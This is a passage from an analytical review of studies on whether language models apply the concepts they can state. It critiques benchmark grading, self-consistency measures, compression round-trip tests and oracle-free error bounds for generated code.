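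Some of the tasks were also hard for reasons that had little to do with the concept. For Pareto optimality, a model had to write a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. A person who understood the concept would probably need paper and a few attempts. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but no model failed more than 27% of those on psychological biases. The researchers respond to the worry about difficulty with examples of mistakes that people would not make, but they picked those examples for that purpose.

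Classification does not require a model to construct anything, so problems with the marking are a more likely explanation for the wrong answers there than difficulty. For the questions about biases, three psychologists read each of 40 Reddit posts, and the majority decided whether the writer showed a given bias. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether someone suspicious of a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism". The models got between 31% and 41% of these questions wrong, compared with 9% to 27% in game theory, where the right answers are clearer.

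Faults in an answer key can account for many apparent errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts traced 30 of 32 supposed errors on one physics benchmark to the benchmark itself. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) lists 262 defects in a test of scientific programming, 192 of which could cause the grader to reject a correct solution. In one of these defects, the task called for a strict boundary but the official solution used "greater than or equal to", the same mistake as the `>=` in the averaging function. These audits don't show how accurate the potemkin labels are, but grading errors probably explain some of the failures on biases.

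The seven models are also old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. Related tests suggest the problem has not disappeared. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three newer models had to infer the rules of an invented physical world and apply them. They passed 6 of 15 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of its five, both times because it dropped or distorted a rule it had already stated correctly.

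Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, report a similar gap in programming. They gave five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 538 faulty Python programs to repair. In one condition, a confident instruction blamed the wrong part of the program. For example, one program called a method `to_back`, but the method's name had been mistyped as `to_backt`. The instruction blamed the code that handled turning right. When asked separately, the models mostly recognised that such instructions did not identify the real cause. But they repaired fewer programs with the wrong instructions than with correct ones, and the three open models did worse with the wrong instructions than with none.

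Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that models follow instructions they know are wrong. Their statistical test only compares repairs under correct and wrong instructions, so it shows that good hints lead to better repairs than bad ones. Asking a model whether an instruction is right also prompts it to doubt the instruction, while telling it to change a certain line does not. A junior programmer might follow a senior colleague's mistaken order for the same reason. The models may have understood the program and deferred to the instruction, or they may never have checked the instruction during the repair.

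### When a model judges its own work

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models about their own output, which is closer to questioning an author about their own program. They tested nine models, adding OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini to the original seven. Each model wrote five instances and five non-instances of every concept. In a separate query, the researchers showed the model each example and asked whether it was an instance. They counted every answer that contradicted what the model had set out to write.

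A second procedure started with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then judged both versions, and the researchers counted every verdict that differed from the expected one. The paper doubles both rates to allow for guessing, but the table gives them before doubling.

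| Model | Contradicted its own examples | Unexpected verdict on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| Overall | 11% | 31% |

The paper takes the contradictions as a sign that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the other seven models contradicted themselves in less than 10% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so only 2% of the time, yet it failed 39% of generation tasks. Those tasks had extra constraints, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can be consistent and still often wrong.

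The two measures also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the worst at recognising its own examples but had the fewest unexpected verdicts on its answers. The second measure depends heavily on how strict the judge is. A model that accepted every answer would give the wrong verdict half the time, because half the answers contain a deliberate error. The prompt also told the judge to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, so a model could reject a right answer over a detail.

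Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the second measure gives a lower bound. If a model rejects an answer that it meant to be right, either the answer or the verdict is wrong. If it accepts a wrong answer that it meant to be right, the procedure misses the mistake. This reasoning supports the table's 31% as the share of verdicts that involve a mistake at some point, but not the paper's doubled figure of 0.62.

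One of the paper's examples shows that a contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which answer is wrong. Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two were third cousins, then judged this answer incorrect. The answer was right, because the brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, and great-grandchildren of siblings are third cousins. Claude's mistake was in the judgment. Similarly, when a programmer gives a wrong answer about a correct program, the mistake may be only in the answer.

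### Encoding and decoding the same text

A round trip is a stricter test of consistency. A model applies a transformation and then reverses it, which should restore the original exactly. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) built such a test from four lossless methods of compressing text. The simplest, run-length encoding, replaces each run of repeated characters with the character and a count, so `aaabbbcc` becomes a3, b3, c2.

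For each of 250 texts, 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters had to predict the encoded form from the text, and the text from the encoded form, without running any code. They did each task in two conditions, once with the program that performs that step and once with only the program that performs the opposite step. The table shows the percentage of texts for which QwQ-32B, the strongest model overall, was right in at least one of five attempts.

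| Method | Encoding, shown the encoder | Encoding, shown the decoder | Decoding, shown the decoder | Decoding, shown the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| LZW | 18.0 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Arithmetic | 27.6 | 41.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Huffman | 0 | 0 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, models often pass the encoding and decoding tasks separately but fail the combined round trip. The published results do not show this directly, because they give separate scores for the four tasks and none for the round trip. Most of those scores are low, which alone would make a complete round trip rare. On a single attempt, QwQ-32B encoded 32% of texts correctly with run-length encoding and decoded 26%. If its errors were independent, it would get both right for only about 8% of texts, even without any conflict between its ideas of encoding and decoding.

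Maveli and colleagues also argue that a model cannot reverse a program by pattern matching. But QwQ-32B encoded text better when it saw only the decoder than when it saw the encoder. The researchers attribute this to the decoder being simpler to reverse than the encoder is to trace. The prompt called the encoded form an "RLE-compressed string", so the model may also have used what it already knew about run-length encoding. Someone who knows the method can encode `aaabbbcc` without reading either program.

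Every model scored zero on Huffman coding, but these scores are weak evidence too. The method gives shorter codes to more frequent characters. When several characters are equally frequent, there can be many equally good sets of codes, but the grader accepts only the set that the given program produces. To find it, a model has to trace how Python's library orders ties. A programmer who understands Huffman coding well could easily get this wrong.

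Arithmetic coding gives better evidence that skill at encoding does not guarantee skill at decoding. After further training on records of running code, QwQ-32B encoded 79% of texts correctly but decoded only 31% correctly. Decoding needs more delicate arithmetic, so the gap may still reflect calculation errors more than a lack of understanding.

### An explanation, a program and a set of tests

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared three things a model can produce for the same programming problem: an explanation of how to solve it, a program and a set of test inputs. It tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B, on 200 contest problems. Another model, o3-mini, marked each explanation against the official one. The programs had to pass the official tests. A set of test inputs counted as good only if it exposed every incorrect program in a collection of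 human submissions.

Explanations scored up to about 20 percentage points higher than programs, and the gap was widest on problems of medium difficulty. This resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it, but a program must also handle details that a correct explanation can leave out, such as what to do with an empty list. The models may have known the method and slipped on a detail, or they may not have understood that detail.

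Giving a model its own explanation before it wrote the program made little difference, and a flawed explanation could make the program worse. The official explanation helped much more on the harder problems. So a model's explanation mostly repeated what it would have used anyway, including its mistakes.

The same was true of tests. When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, their programs passed those tests up to 40 percentage points more often than the official ones. When the inputs were random and the outputs came from a correct solution, the gap was at most 5 points. The models' own inputs may have been easier, but much of the difference probably arose because a model that misread a problem made the same mistake in its program and its expected outputs.

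Zhang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 whether its own programs were correct. Its judgements became less accurate as the problems got harder, but more accurate again on the hardest ones. They interpret this rise as a sign that the model can recognise its mistakes. But most of its programs for the hardest problems were wrong, so a model that judged every solution to a hard problem incorrect would also score well on them.

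### Checking answers without a key

Consistency checks don't require a person to write the right answers. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what such a check can guarantee for programs. A model writes several programs for the same task, and a computer runs them on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong.

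Let *E* be the probability that a program written by the model gives a wrong output on a random input, and let *I* be the probability that two such programs disagree. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Each is wrong with probability *E*, so *I* is at most 2*E*, which means *E* is at least *I*/2. If pairs of programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's error rate is at least 5%.

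The bound works in only one direction, so *I* can be 0 even when every program is wrong. For example, if every program a model writes for the averaging task contains `>=`, they all return the same wrong answer, 10/3, for [4, 0, 6]. In experiments with 16 models, disagreement among ten programs revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Using 50 programs raised that share by 8 percentage points.

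Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, and they prove that none can occur if each task has exactly one correct output for every input. Real tasks often allow more than one. For example, if a task description doesn't define the average of an empty list, one program may return 0 and another may raise an error, and both may be acceptable.

Using several models instead of one can expose more errors, since Zhang and colleagues found that different models together made a wider range of mistakes than one model did. It would still miss some errors, because most pairs of faulty model-written programs passed and failed very similar sets of tests, even when different models had written them. Human programmers' mistakes varied much more.

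A consistency check adds little to questions about what a program does, since running the program usually answers them, but it is more useful for questions about purpose. Maveli and colleagues mention an earlier test, Round-Trip Correctness, in which a model describes a program in words and then writes it again from the description. If the model describes the faulty averaging function as finding the average of the positive numbers, the new version will probably use `>`, and running both on [4, 0, 6] will show the difference. But the model could also pass by paraphrasing the program line by line, which would let it rebuild the program exactly without stating what the program is for.
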